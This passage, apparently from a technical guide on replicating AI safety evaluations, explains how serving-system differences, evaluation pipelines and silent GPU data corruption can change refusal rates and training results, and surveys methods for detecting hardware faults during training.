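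change in compliance rate = (b − c) / N

If the serving system has no effect on the average compliance rate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and the standard error of the change in the rate is about √(b + c) / N, where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction and N is the number of prompts. With 28 flips towards compliance and 12 towards refusal, the rate rises by 16/440, or 3.6 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The change is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Someone who ignored the pairing and treated 15.9% and 19.5% as rates from different prompts would calculate a standard error of 2.6 points and conclude that the change could easily be chance.

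In Kadadekar's study of 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. The changes clearly leaned towards refusal, although they weren't independent because the same prompts recurred across models and batch sizes. The net change was 78 answers in a study of 127,224 records, which is too small to matter for an average score.

A comparison of two training methods depends on averages. A flip on a single request matters more to a developer who keeps a list of requests that the model must always refuse, or to an attacker who can send the same request many times.

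The test should also include harmless prompts. At 2 bits, one model in the cache study fulfilled 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before, while its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. Testing both kinds of prompt shows that the model can no longer tell them apart.

### Evidence from outside safety

Hochlehnert and colleagues' *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examines reproducibility in research on reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A small numerical difference can therefore change a token at many points. Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Across these settings, the standard deviation of one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero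 in FP32.

The competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for testing a model once at temperature 0, and they provide a version of vLLM that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. Refusals are usually short, which should make them less sensitive to numerical precision, but this may not apply to models that reason at length before deciding whether to refuse.

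The rest of the evaluation pipeline can affect scores far more than rounding does. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 10 models and found 15 kinds of failure. Several concern settings that a replicator could easily change by accident:

| Setting | What went wrong | Effect on one model's score |
|---|---|---|
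| Stop sequence | Generation ended at the first line break, before the model had answered | 85.9 points lower |
| Maximum answer length | The limit of 5 tokens was below the provider's minimum of 16, so every request failed | 0.3% instead of 81.4% |
| Invalid answers | The score left them out, and only 2 of 1,000 answers were valid | 100% instead of 0.2% |
| Temperature | The paper specified random sampling, but the released program didn't use it | 40-point difference |

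In the last case, 274 of 500 answers changed between correct and incorrect. When the team applied the same rules to all the benchmarks, nine of the 10 models moved by at least three places in at least one ranking. Some of those rules are debatable, such as whether to accept a correct answer in the wrong format, so the new rankings aren't necessarily right. But they show that a ranking can depend on choices unrelated to the model.

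In safety tests, a judge may count an empty or broken answer as safe because it contains no harmful help. A mistake that would ruin a mathematics score could therefore improve a safety score. A replicator should count empty, cut-off and unreadable answers separately.

### Comparing models on two systems

A replicator who wants to know whether a safety result depends on the serving system can test the same trained models on two systems:

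1. Choose one system and put the same prompts to every model in the comparison, including the original team's checkpoints if they are available. Keep the chat template, stop sequence, length limit, number format and cache format the same for all of them. Use batch-invariant kernels if the system supports them, and save every answer in full.
2. Repeat the test on the same system. Any flips between these two rounds are the system's own noise. If there are none, later flips must have another cause.
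3. Put the same prompts to the same models on the second system, and have the same judge score all the saved answers. Scoring one set of answers twice shows how many flips come from the judge.
4. Make a two-by-two table for each model and read the answers that flipped. In Kadadekar's first experiment, this step removed almost three quarters of the apparent flips that were checked.
5. Compare the gap between the methods on the two systems. For each prompt, count compliance as 1 and refusal as 0, subtract the baseline's result from the new method's on each system, and then subtract the first system's difference from the second's. The average over all prompts is the change in the gap, and its standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √N.

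Suppose the baseline model fulfils 14% of harmful requests on the first system and 17% on the second, while the model trained with the new method fulfils 10% and 13%. Both scores are 3 points higher on the second system, but the gap is still 4 points, so the comparison holds for these models. If the model trained with the new method instead fulfilled 17% on the second system, its advantage would disappear. The replicator should then change one setting at a time, starting with the cache format and the chat template, because these can affect one model much more than another.

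A company's hosted service usually hides the batch size and the cache format, so a replicator who uses one can carry out only part of this procedure. Repeating the test at different times of day will at least show how much the answers vary with server load.

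## How often hardware computes wrong results, and what this does to a model

Silent data corruption (SDC) is rare, but a defective chip can cause it in every run that uses that chip, and the errors can be far larger than rounding differences.

### Causes, and why error correction misses them

Some chips leave the factory with a weak circuit that fails only under certain conditions, and others wear out. Zheng and colleagues, who studied ByteDance's training clusters, report that the GPU vendor attributes the wear to long periods of intensive computation, which put electrical stress on the circuits and slowly change their resistance until some operations give wrong results.

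Radiation can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, but it probably explains few of ByteDance's cases. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), a second team that worked on the company's clusters, found in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* that every fault they detected recurred on the GPU where it first appeared. One GPU passed all its offline tests after a reboot, but its fault returned a month later.

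Data-centre GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). The memory stores a few check bits with each piece of data, and common codes can correct one flipped bit or detect two. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out that ECC can't detect errors that arise during a computation. If a faulty unit multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 14, the chip stores 14 with the check bits for 14. When it reads the number back, the bits match, so ECC detects no error.

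Memory faults occasionally get past error-correcting code (ECC) as well. Lei and colleagues found a GPU on which one stored bit changed between the forward and backward passes without triggering ECC. Zheng and colleagues, however, rule out memory as the source of their cases because ECC protects it.

The only way to find a GPU that computes wrong results is to check the results themselves, because other monitoring doesn't help much. On the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, the number of ECC errors was unrelated to the wrong results, and clock speeds and temperatures looked normal.

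The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. In BF16, flipping the last fraction bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

### The 23 defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed faults. Ten had failed offline tests based on real training workloads, and the other 13 were found when training jobs crashed or behaved strangely. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter in the first two months of use, and another 10% within six months. The remaining 40% appeared after about a year. The error rate usually rose after the first fault. Passing a test when new is therefore weak evidence that a GPU still works a year later.

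The faults appeared in many operations. Four GPUs first failed in an ordinary matrix multiplication, four in a kernel for mixture-of-experts models and three in attention. The other 12 first failed in six other kinds of kernel.

Some faults affected only certain number formats. The team tested matrix multiplication in six formats on four of the GPUs. All four gave correct results in BF16 and FP16, the usual formats for training, but each failed in FP32, the 64-bit format FP64, or both. The team suggests this is because units for longer numbers have more transistors that can fail. Four GPUs are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a chip can train correctly in BF16 and then give wrong answers when a replicator switches to FP32 for a more precise evaluation.

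Errors can also depend on the input values. One GPU made FP32 errors only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and its average error was below 0.001. Another got every FP64 multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal.

A defective GPU may fail only occasionally, even with the same inputs. When the team replayed the workload that had exposed each fault, the share of wrong results ranged from 100% to about one in 100 million. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run had a different loss. They traced that fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it about 920,000 times. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

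These conditions are hard to recreate in a general stress test. According to Zheng and colleagues, such tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs.

When a hardware fault does have visible effects, they often look like a software bug. In one case, a GPU made an error while assigning tokens to experts, and the program later stopped with a message about mismatched array sizes, although the code it pointed to was correct. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in six of them. The spikes often came at different steps, which made the engineers suspect the hardware.

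### Comparing published frequencies

Published frequencies count different things:

| Training | Events counted | Number | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Interruptions attributed to SDC | 6 in 54 days | About 3.5 million |
| Gemini | Estimated SDC events | One every week or two | Unknown |
| ByteDance | All detected incidents | 18 in 35 million GPU-hours | About 1.9 million |
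| ByteDance | Incidents visible as failures | 3 in 35 million GPU-hours | About 11.7 million |

The Llama 3 rate assumes that all 16,000 GPUs ran for the full 54 days, for a total of about 21 million GPU-hours. Google used its own TPU chips for Gemini, and its estimate can't be converted into a rate per chip without the number of chips.

ByteDance found its 18 incidents with AEGIS, a system that checks computations during training. Only three caused visible failures, such as a loss that was no longer a number, so a team that waited for such failures would have missed the other 15. These three incidents give the fairest comparison with Llama 3, because Meta counted interruptions. On that basis, Meta's rate was about three times as high, but with only six events at Meta and three at ByteDance, chance could explain much of the gap.

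ByteDance's total gives a rough estimate for other projects:

expected incidents = GPU-hours / 1.94 million

Fine-tuning a model on 8 GPUs for a day takes 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours, so the chance of an incident is roughly 1 in 10,000. A hundred such runs would have about a 1% chance of at least one incident. Training on 10,000 GPUs for 60 days takes 14.4 million GPU-hours, so the expected number of incidents is about seven.

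The rate is a minimum because Lei and colleagues could count only the incidents they detected. To save time, AEGIS checked only a sample of some computations, and it didn't cover every operation. Other tests found a defective GPU that AEGIS had missed.

All the GPUs had also passed stress tests before they entered the cluster. If a quarter of defective GPUs fail before deployment, as in the study of 23, a lab that skips such tests would have about a third more defective GPUs in use. The rate fell as ByteDance removed defective GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second. If both halves covered the same number of GPU-hours, the chance of an incident during the one-day fine-tune would be about 1 in 7,000 at the first rate and 1 in 18,000 at the second.

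The calculation also spreads the incidents evenly over all GPUs, although all 18 occurred on 13 GPUs. If the 35 million GPU-hours came from 10,000 GPUs running for about 146 days each, about 1 GPU in 770 would have been defective. A lab that used a single 8-GPU server for 146 days would then have had about a 1% chance of getting at least one defective GPU.

That 1% matters more to a small lab than the 1 in 10,000. ByteDance removed GPUs after confirming their faults, but a lab without such checks would keep using them. The time between incidents on ByteDance's defective GPUs varied from seconds to days, so one defective GPU could spoil a whole set of experiments or affect only a few runs.

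Even so, a single surprising score is very weak evidence of a defective GPU. In the invented example at the start, ordinary variation reversed the ranking in about a quarter of single-run replications, far more often than SDC would affect a one-day run.

### Training on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed tests for silent data corruption (SDC). They call these servers unhealthy nodes. Some had passed the tests at first and failed only after customers had used them for training. The team paired each unhealthy node with a healthy one and ran the same deterministic training on both, so any difference came from the hardware. They measured the effects of SDC on single computations, single training steps and whole training runs.

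#### Single computations

The team compared the output of every attention and feed-forward module in a 16-layer model. After each comparison, they replaced the unhealthy node's output with the correct one so that errors couldn't build up. Three of the 15 nodes made no errors in this test. On most of the others, less than 0.002% of the attention outputs in the forward pass were wrong, but on the worst node 2.9% were.

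In the worst cases, the wrong values differed from the correct ones by factors of hundreds or more. The errors came in bursts, separated by long periods when a node computed everything correctly.

#### Single training steps

For the next test, the team used a model with the design and size of Llama 3 8B. They let errors build up within a step and then copied the correct weights to the unhealthy node before the next one. For each step, they calculated

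noise ratio = ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient on the healthy node, g′ is the gradient on the unhealthy one, and the double bars mean the overall size of a set of numbers. The highest ratio on any node was 5.1%, and on 12 of the 15 nodes it stayed below 2%. The few badly wrong values therefore had little effect on the overall gradient, at least during these runs.

#### Pretraining

The team then trained the same model for 2,500 steps without any corrections. The losses stayed almost the same while the weights drifted apart. The weights drifted at a similar speed on most nodes, even though some nodes made errors far more often than others. On one node, the weights matched the healthy node's exactly until about step 450 and then drifted quickly.

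The team concludes that an error mainly pushes training onto a slightly different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the weights drift from those of an error-free run. This drift alone doesn't mean that the model is worse.

#### Fine-tuning

The final test is the closest to safety training. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice tasks, once on each unhealthy node. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on a healthy node with the same seed and again with a new one. They then measured each model's accuracy and how often its answers differed from those of the healthy model with the original seed:

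| Task | Accuracy, healthy node | Accuracy, new seed | Accuracy, unhealthy nodes | Answers changed by new seed | Most answers changed on an unhealthy node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.5% | 89.7–90.8%, and one at 0% | 6.7% | 6.2%, and one at 100% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 38.8% | 34.5–38.6% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 87.9% | 84.2–88.3% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 86.3% | 83.4–87.1% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
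| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.3% | 89.9–90.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 87.6% | 87.1–88.1%, and one at 0% | 10.0% | 7.0%, and one at 100% |

In 28 of the 90 fine-tuning runs, the model gave the same answers as the model fine-tuned on healthy hardware. Two nodes matched on all six tasks, although both had failed the provider's tests. In 82 runs, the share of changed answers was no larger than with a new seed. Six of the eight exceptions were on ScienceQA. The comparison is rough because the team tried only one new seed per task, and a different seed might have changed more or fewer answers.

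A fault can also make a model look better. A model trained on one unhealthy node scored 88.3% on ScienceQA, 4.1 points above the model trained on a healthy node. Changing the seed alone raised the score by 3.7 points, so nobody could have recognised the fault from the accuracy.

The other two exceptions came from a single node, whose model scored zero on both CosmosQA and RACE. On CosmosQA, the loss had spiked near the end of fine-tuning. Other nodes had spikes in the middle of the run, but their models recovered and finished with normal scores. A fault late in a short fine-tune is especially risky because the model has little training left in which to recover.

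Each of these experiments ran on a single node. In a larger job, many nodes average their gradients, so with 100 nodes, an error in one node's gradient shrinks to a hundredth of its size. Averaging doesn't help if the error is infinite or extremely large. The pretraining runs were also short, and none had a loss spike, although Ma and colleagues note that spikes occur in longer runs.

### Injecting faults on purpose

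Defective machines are scarce, and nobody can choose when or where they fail. Some researchers therefore simulate faults by flipping bits during training on a healthy machine. This lets them compare the effects of the same kind of error in different parts of the computation.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to matrix-multiply instructions on a single GPU. They first trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the final loss.

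Faults in the backward pass did far more harm than faults in the forward pass. Errors in the backward pass go straight into the gradients that update the weights. The size of the gradient was normally about 2, but backward faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs, and occasionally to infinity.

The damage also depended on how often the faults occurred. The team flipped a high exponent bit in one operation at four different rates:

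| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

At the lowest fault rate, the model recovered fully. In longer runs, where faults occurred in the most vulnerable backward operations about once every 100 steps, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

Most training programs limit the damage by gradient clipping. If the overall size of the gradient exceeds a limit, the program multiplies every gradient by

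scale = limit / size of the gradient

With a limit of 1 and a size of 1,000, for example, the scale is 0.001. Clipping prevented most of the severe damage in these experiments. If the size is infinite, however, the scale is zero and the program discards the gradients for the whole step. One faulty GPU could waste a step's work on all the thousands of GPUs in a job. The optimizer would still change the weights, using only the momentum from earlier steps.

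In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared faults in different parts of two small models, with 124 and 135 million weights. During 1% of the training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They recorded the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end.

In the forward pass, faults in the queries and keys, which attention uses to set how much each token draws on others, did the most lasting damage. These faults changed the loss only slightly at first, so they would be hard to notice. Faults in most other parts caused larger changes that faded as training continued. In the backward pass, faults did similar damage in almost every part.

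Small gradients are particularly vulnerable because many of their exponent bits are 0, and changing one of these to 1 makes the number larger. Changing a single exponent bit can turn a gradient of about 0.00000095 into 0.0625, which is 65,536 times as large.

Both papers find that the backward pass is vulnerable, but they differ on the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues saw little lasting effect on the loss from forward faults, while Xia and colleagues found lasting damage from faults in queries and keys. Part of the difference may come from the number of errors, since Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time. Their test could also count even small damage as lasting, because their healthy runs ended with losses that differed by less than 0.0005.

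Injected faults may not behave like real ones. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their experiments as stress tests, with fault rates far above those in production. Xia and colleagues simulated brief errors that leave the chip unharmed, whereas the incidents Lei and colleagues detected came from lasting faults. Real faults can also depend on the load and the input values, and one defective unit may repeatedly produce the same few wrong values. On one of ByteDance's GPUs, the errors formed a regular pattern in the output because they all came from one unit.

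Real hardware errors may also occur in different operations from injected ones. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into BF16 matrix multiplications, which worked correctly on all four GPUs in the format test by Zheng and colleagues. Ma and colleagues suspect that many of their nodes' errors arose outside matrix multiplication, because checksums on matrix multiplications rarely detected any. Fault injection is good evidence about how an error spreads, but weaker evidence about which errors real chips make.

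### What this means for refusals

These studies measured loss, weights, gradients and accuracy, but not refusals or other safety scores, so any conclusion about how SDC affects safety training is indirect.

The fine-tuning results by Ma and colleagues are the best guide to how faulty hardware might affect safety training. If safety training responds as fine-tuning did, most runs on faulty hardware would differ from runs on working hardware about as much as runs with different seeds differ from each other. That difference can still be large, as the results of Fraser and colleagues showed. Training with several seeds on several machines would keep one faulty run from determining the result.

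There is no evidence that SDC generally makes models refuse more or less often. Errors on different devices would probably shift the score in different directions, so the main risk is the one described earlier, in which each method's model is trained on a separate machine.

The model that scored zero on two tasks might also answer harmful requests with garbled text, which a judge may count as safe. Its scores on ordinary questions would show that it was broken.

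Smaller failures are harder to rule out, because a normal loss doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. In one test by Xia and colleagues, faults raised the final loss of a model with about 1 billion weights by only 0.017, yet its most probable next token differed from the healthy model's in 5.8% of cases. If such changes affected the first word of a reply to a harmful request, they could turn a refusal into compliance. The cache compression that made Mistral refuse less often while hardly changing its perplexity was a different kind of error, but it also suggests that refusals can be more fragile than general measures of quality.

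A direct test could repeat the fine-tuning experiment with refusal training. A team would train the same model on healthy and unhealthy nodes, with several seeds on each. It would then generate all the answers on one healthy machine, because a defective GPU could corrupt the answers even if the training had gone well.

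## Detecting wrong results while training runs

A defective GPU does the least harm if the team finds it before training starts. But advance tests miss many faults, so some teams also check their results during the run.

### Tests before training

GPU makers supply diagnostic programs that run a fixed series of tests on a chip and can take several hours. Lei and colleagues cite earlier work at ByteDance in which these programs found about 70% of faulty devices. In their own experiment, the vendor's tests found only 2 of 8 machines that had previously computed wrong results.

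The rates differ because the eight machines had already passed offline tests before they entered the training cluster. Suppose a company's new GPUs include 100 defective ones, and diagnostics find 70 of them. The company returns those and puts the other 30 into service. If it later runs the same diagnostics on the 30, it will find only faults that have worsened or that happened not to appear the first time. Lei and colleagues give this explanation for their low figure. Their sample is small, but the entire 95% interval, from 3% to 65%, is below 70%.

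If a provider already screens the GPUs it rents out, passing the same diagnostics again is weak evidence that a GPU works, as it was for the company's remaining 30.

Other tests imitate the planned training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which every machine runs one training step on the same input, using the same small model with the structure of the one in training. Healthy machines should produce the same bits. The cloud provider that supplied the faulty nodes for Ma and colleagues also trains a small language model on each node and compares the output with stored correct values.

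These tests can still miss a fault that appears rarely or only with certain inputs. In one case, Wan and colleagues traced wrong results to a fault that depended on the number format. Short tests did not reproduce it, and identifying the faulty machines took more than eight hours of stress testing.

### Alarms on the loss and the gradient

The simplest checks during training use numbers the trainer already calculates. Wan and colleagues treat a fivefold jump in the loss or in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) as a sign of a fault. They also watch for NaN, short for "not a number", which a computer returns for undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity. Almost any calculation that includes a NaN gives NaN, so a single one can quickly spread through a model.

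An alarm triggered by NaN values or a jump in the loss doesn't identify the cause. In one month of ByteDance's largest jobs, Wan and colleagues traced three NaN incidents to the infrastructure and one to the user's code. Bad data or a high learning rate can also make the loss jump.

Many hardware errors are too small to trigger these alarms. On the worst node that Ma and colleagues tested, the errors never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient. Even if an error of that size had pointed in the same direction as the gradient, the norm would have grown by a factor of only 1.051, far below 5. An alarm set at 1.05 would go off constantly, because the norm usually varies by more than that between batches.

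An alarm may also come too late, because the loss can look normal while a node makes errors. If the loss eventually spikes, the most recent checkpoint may already contain the effects of earlier errors.

### Detecting harmful updates

Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the changes that the optimizer is about to make to the weights, because a corrupted gradient does harm only through these changes. For each group of weights, their detector squares the changes, averages them and takes the square root. It keeps the largest result over all groups, R, as its measure of the size of the update. It flags a step if

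change in R > μ / (α × √G)

Here μ is the average change in R between steps during the warm-up phase at the start of training, and α sets the sensitivity. G is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, measured before clipping.

The team recommends α = 0.05. If the gradient norm rises by 1, the detector flags a change in R that is more than 20 times the average. If the norm rises by 100, a change of twice the average is enough. If the norm stays level or falls, G is zero and the formula can't flag the step, however much R changes. The detector separately flags any infinite or invalid gradient norm.

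After flagging a step, the trainer computes it again before continuing. A healthy chip should give the same result, so a different one suggests a fault. The team tested this on three sizes of model, each trained for 10,000 steps. They injected a fault about once every 100 steps and let it last for up to five steps:

| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and recomputation |
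|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Without the detector, the faults set the models back by roughly 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With it, the loss returned to normal, and the time per step rose by about 1% or less. The detector raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs.

The team tested the detector under favourable conditions. They injected faults into the two backward operations where faults had done the most damage, and switched the faults off while repeating a step, but a defective GPU might make another error during the repeat. The detector also ignores small errors by design, so it can protect a model from large disruptions but can't guarantee that every result was correct.

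### TrainSDC

Xia and colleagues combine three protections in a system called TrainSDC. The first covers the queries and keys in attention, where their earlier experiments found the most lasting damage from faults in the forward pass. The trainer calculates the queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the two results.

The fingerprints use XOR, an operation that returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying XOR to 0110, 0011 and 1010 in turn gives 1111. If a fault changes 0011 to 0111, the result becomes 1011. Two changes in the same bit position would cancel, so TrainSDC adds a second fingerprint that also depends on where each number is in the tensor.

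The second protection covers other forward computations. Each layer of the model adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts to a running total. TrainSDC measures how much each addition changes the typical size of the numbers in this total, and compares the change with the median on the other GPUs. If one GPU differs from the others by much more than usual, the trainer discards the gradients and repeats the step. This check needs several GPUs that hold copies of the same model.

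The third protection makes errors in the backward pass less harmful without detecting them. The trainer multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. Without faults, this leaves the update unchanged, but it changes the gradients' exponent bits while the GPU is computing them.

In the example from the previous section, one wrong exponent bit turned a gradient of about 0.00000095 into 0.0625. After scaling, the same gradient is 0.03125 and that bit is 1 instead of 0, so flipping it makes the number 65,536 times smaller instead of larger. The model loses one gradient value for one step, which is much less harmful than using a hugely enlarged value. Scaling by this amount doesn't help if the highest exponent bit flips, because that bit is still 0 for every number smaller than 2.

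Xia and colleagues tested the system on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, training both from random weights on six GPUs. They injected 813 faults over 814 steps, with each fault corrupting either 10 or 100,000 numbers. They also tested simple alarms and their own version of the update detector. The table shows how far Llama's final loss was from that of a fault-free run:

| Protection | Extra time per step | Loss difference, 10 numbers per fault | Loss difference, 100,000 numbers per fault |
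|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.0172 | Training failed |
| Alarm on loss spikes | About 0% | 0.0172 | 0.115 |
| Alarm on infinity and NaN | About 0% | 0.0172 | 0.118 |
| Update detector | 12.1% | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | −0.00004 | 0.0006 |

The simple alarms prevented complete failure under the larger faults but did not help with the smaller ones. The results for Qwen were similar, although TrainSDC added 6.76% to Qwen's time per step.

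TrainSDC achieved good results despite detecting only 43% of the forward faults in Llama and 41% in Qwen when each fault corrupted 10 numbers. Much of the benefit came from scaling, which by itself reduced the loss difference to 0.0003 for Llama and 0.0011 for Qwen. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, both models needed all three protections, not just scaling. TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

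The injected faults were brief, and none were injected into the repeated steps. A GPU with a lasting fault could calculate the same wrong queries twice, so their fingerprints would match.

The update detector added about 12% overhead in the later test but only about 1% in the original paper. One likely reason is that it examines every weight once per step, however much text the step contains. Each GPU processed 8 sequences per step in the later test, compared with 512 on a single GPU in the original experiments. Fine-tuning often uses small batches too, so replicators should measure the overhead on their own setup.

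### Checksums for matrix multiplication

A checksum is a small value that a program computes in two mathematically equivalent ways. If the two answers disagree, at least one calculation is wrong. For matrix multiplication, the usual checksum relies on the rule

(AB)1 = A(B1)

A and B are matrices, and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by this column adds up the numbers in each row. The left side multiplies A by B and then adds up the rows of the product. The right side adds up the rows of B first and multiplies A by the totals. The two sides are equal because grouping matrix multiplications differently doesn't change the exact result.

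Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. Their product is

AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

Its rows add up to 41 and 93. By the other route, the rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying by A gives

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41

3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a faulty GPU returns 58 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 101, while the other route still gives 93. The mismatch shows that the error is in the second row, and a similar check on the columns would show that it is in the second column. But errors within a row can cancel. If one number is 8 too high and another is 8 too low, the row's total is still correct.

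The checksum needs little arithmetic compared with the multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations, and the checksum takes about 4n². With 4,096 rows, the checksum adds 0.05% to the arithmetic, although moving the data around the chip adds further overhead.

#### How rounding hides errors

In 16-bit formats, rounding can change a total by more than a fault does. Suppose a chip calculates with many digits but stores each result with only three. One row of a product contains four numbers, each 200.4. The chip stores each as 200, so the row adds up to 800. Calculating the total without this rounding gives 801.6, a difference of 1.6 even though no fault has occurred.

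Now suppose a fault adds 1 to one of the numbers. The chip stores 201.4 as 201, the row adds up to 801, and the difference falls to 0.6, so the faulty result looks better than the correct one.

A program can allow for rounding by ignoring differences below a limit. Ma and colleagues used a standard limit based on the number of terms in each sum and the precision of the format. The theory behind this limit applies only when the number of terms times the relative rounding step is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, the product is about 0.0005 in FP32 but 32 in BF16. When the team tried the check in BF16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy nodes.

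They therefore tested the checksums in FP32. The check frequently detected errors on one faulty node but few or none on the others. The team suggests that the errors on those nodes may have been too small to exceed the limit or may have occurred outside matrix multiplication. It adds that the extra checks kept the chips less busy, which may have made the faults rarer. The switch to FP32 is another possible reason, because some of ByteDance's defective GPUs made errors in some formats but not others.

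#### Summing before the result is rounded

AEGIS, the system that Lei and colleagues built for ByteDance, avoids much of the rounding. Modern GPUs multiply BF16 numbers, add the products in a 32-bit accumulator, and round to BF16 only when they store the result. AEGIS adds up each row while the numbers are still in the accumulator. In the three-digit example, this gives a difference of 0 without the fault and 1 with it.

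To test the method, Lei and colleagues injected errors of different sizes into operations during training. They expressed each size as a multiple of the median difference that rounding causes in the 32-bit sums:

| Size of error | Detected with 16-bit sums | Detected with 32-bit sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

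With 16-bit sums, an error had to be about 10,000 times as large as with more precise sums to be detected with similar reliability. The engineers also never located a fault in production using 16-bit sums. More precise sums make checksums practical in BF16 training, but the checksums still can't detect errors outside the operations they cover.

### Other checks in AEGIS

#### An identity for attention

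Attention multiplies a matrix P by a matrix of values, V, to produce its output, O. Each row of P specifies how much one token draws on every token, and its entries add up to 1. In the backward pass, the trainer starts with dO, the gradient of the loss with respect to O, and calculates the gradient for V:

dV = PᵀdO

The raised T means that rows and columns change places. Multiplying by 1ᵀ, a row of ones, adds up each column:

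1ᵀdV = 1ᵀPᵀdO = (P1)ᵀdO = 1ᵀdO

The last step follows because each row of P sums to 1, so P1 is a column of ones. Each column of dV must therefore have the same total as the corresponding column of dO.

For example, let P = [[1, 0], [0.25, 0.75]] and let dO be a single column containing 4 and 8. The first entry of dV is 1 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6, and the second is 0 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 6. The entries of dO and dV both add up to 12. If a fault changes 0.75 to 0.5, the second entry of dV becomes 4 and its total falls to 10.

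This one check covers several calculations. To save memory, FlashAttention recalculates P in the backward pass instead of storing it, using the queries, the keys and a scaling value saved for each row in the forward pass. If an error makes the scaling value inconsistent with the new calculation, the rows of P no longer add up to 1 and the totals disagree. But if the queries or keys were already wrong before attention, both passes use the same wrong inputs. The rows still add up to 1, so the identity still holds and the check doesn't detect the error.

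#### Fingerprints of repeated work

To save memory, many trainers discard some intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. In deterministic mode, both calculations should give the same bits. AEGIS makes an XOR fingerprint of each result and reports an error if the two fingerprints differ.

A chain of operations needs only one fingerprint, at the end, because an earlier error usually changes the final result. The method works for operations that have no convenient checksum, such as normalization, and it needs no allowance for rounding. It can't detect errors that occur identically both times or errors in operations that the trainer performs only once.

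Software bugs, as well as hardware faults, can cause fingerprints to differ. In one case, AEGIS reported a mismatch because a bug in ByteDance's training framework made a program write outside its assigned memory.

#### The adaptive threshold and confirmation

The algebraic checks still need a limit for rounding differences, and the right limit changes as the model trains, so AEGIS adjusts it automatically. If a difference exceeds the limit, AEGIS marks the calculation as suspicious and raises the limit, for example by doubling it. If it finds nothing suspicious for a while, it gradually lowers the limit.

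When a difference exceeds the limit, AEGIS saves the row with the largest difference and the input needed to recalculate it. It later repeats this small part of the calculation and reports an error only if the bits differ. A limit that is too low therefore causes extra work but no false reports. If the limit is too high, small errors can go undetected.

AEGIS runs the repeated calculations mostly when a GPU would otherwise be idle. In large jobs, different GPUs often hold different layers of the model, and each has to wait for results from the others. AEGIS also reserves a short period at the end of each step for any remaining checks.

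AEGIS also compares checksum differences across GPUs that perform the same operation on different text. It issues a warning if one GPU's difference is far above the others, for example a million times the 90th percentile. Such a warning is weaker evidence than a confirmed mismatch.

### Results from ByteDance's clusters

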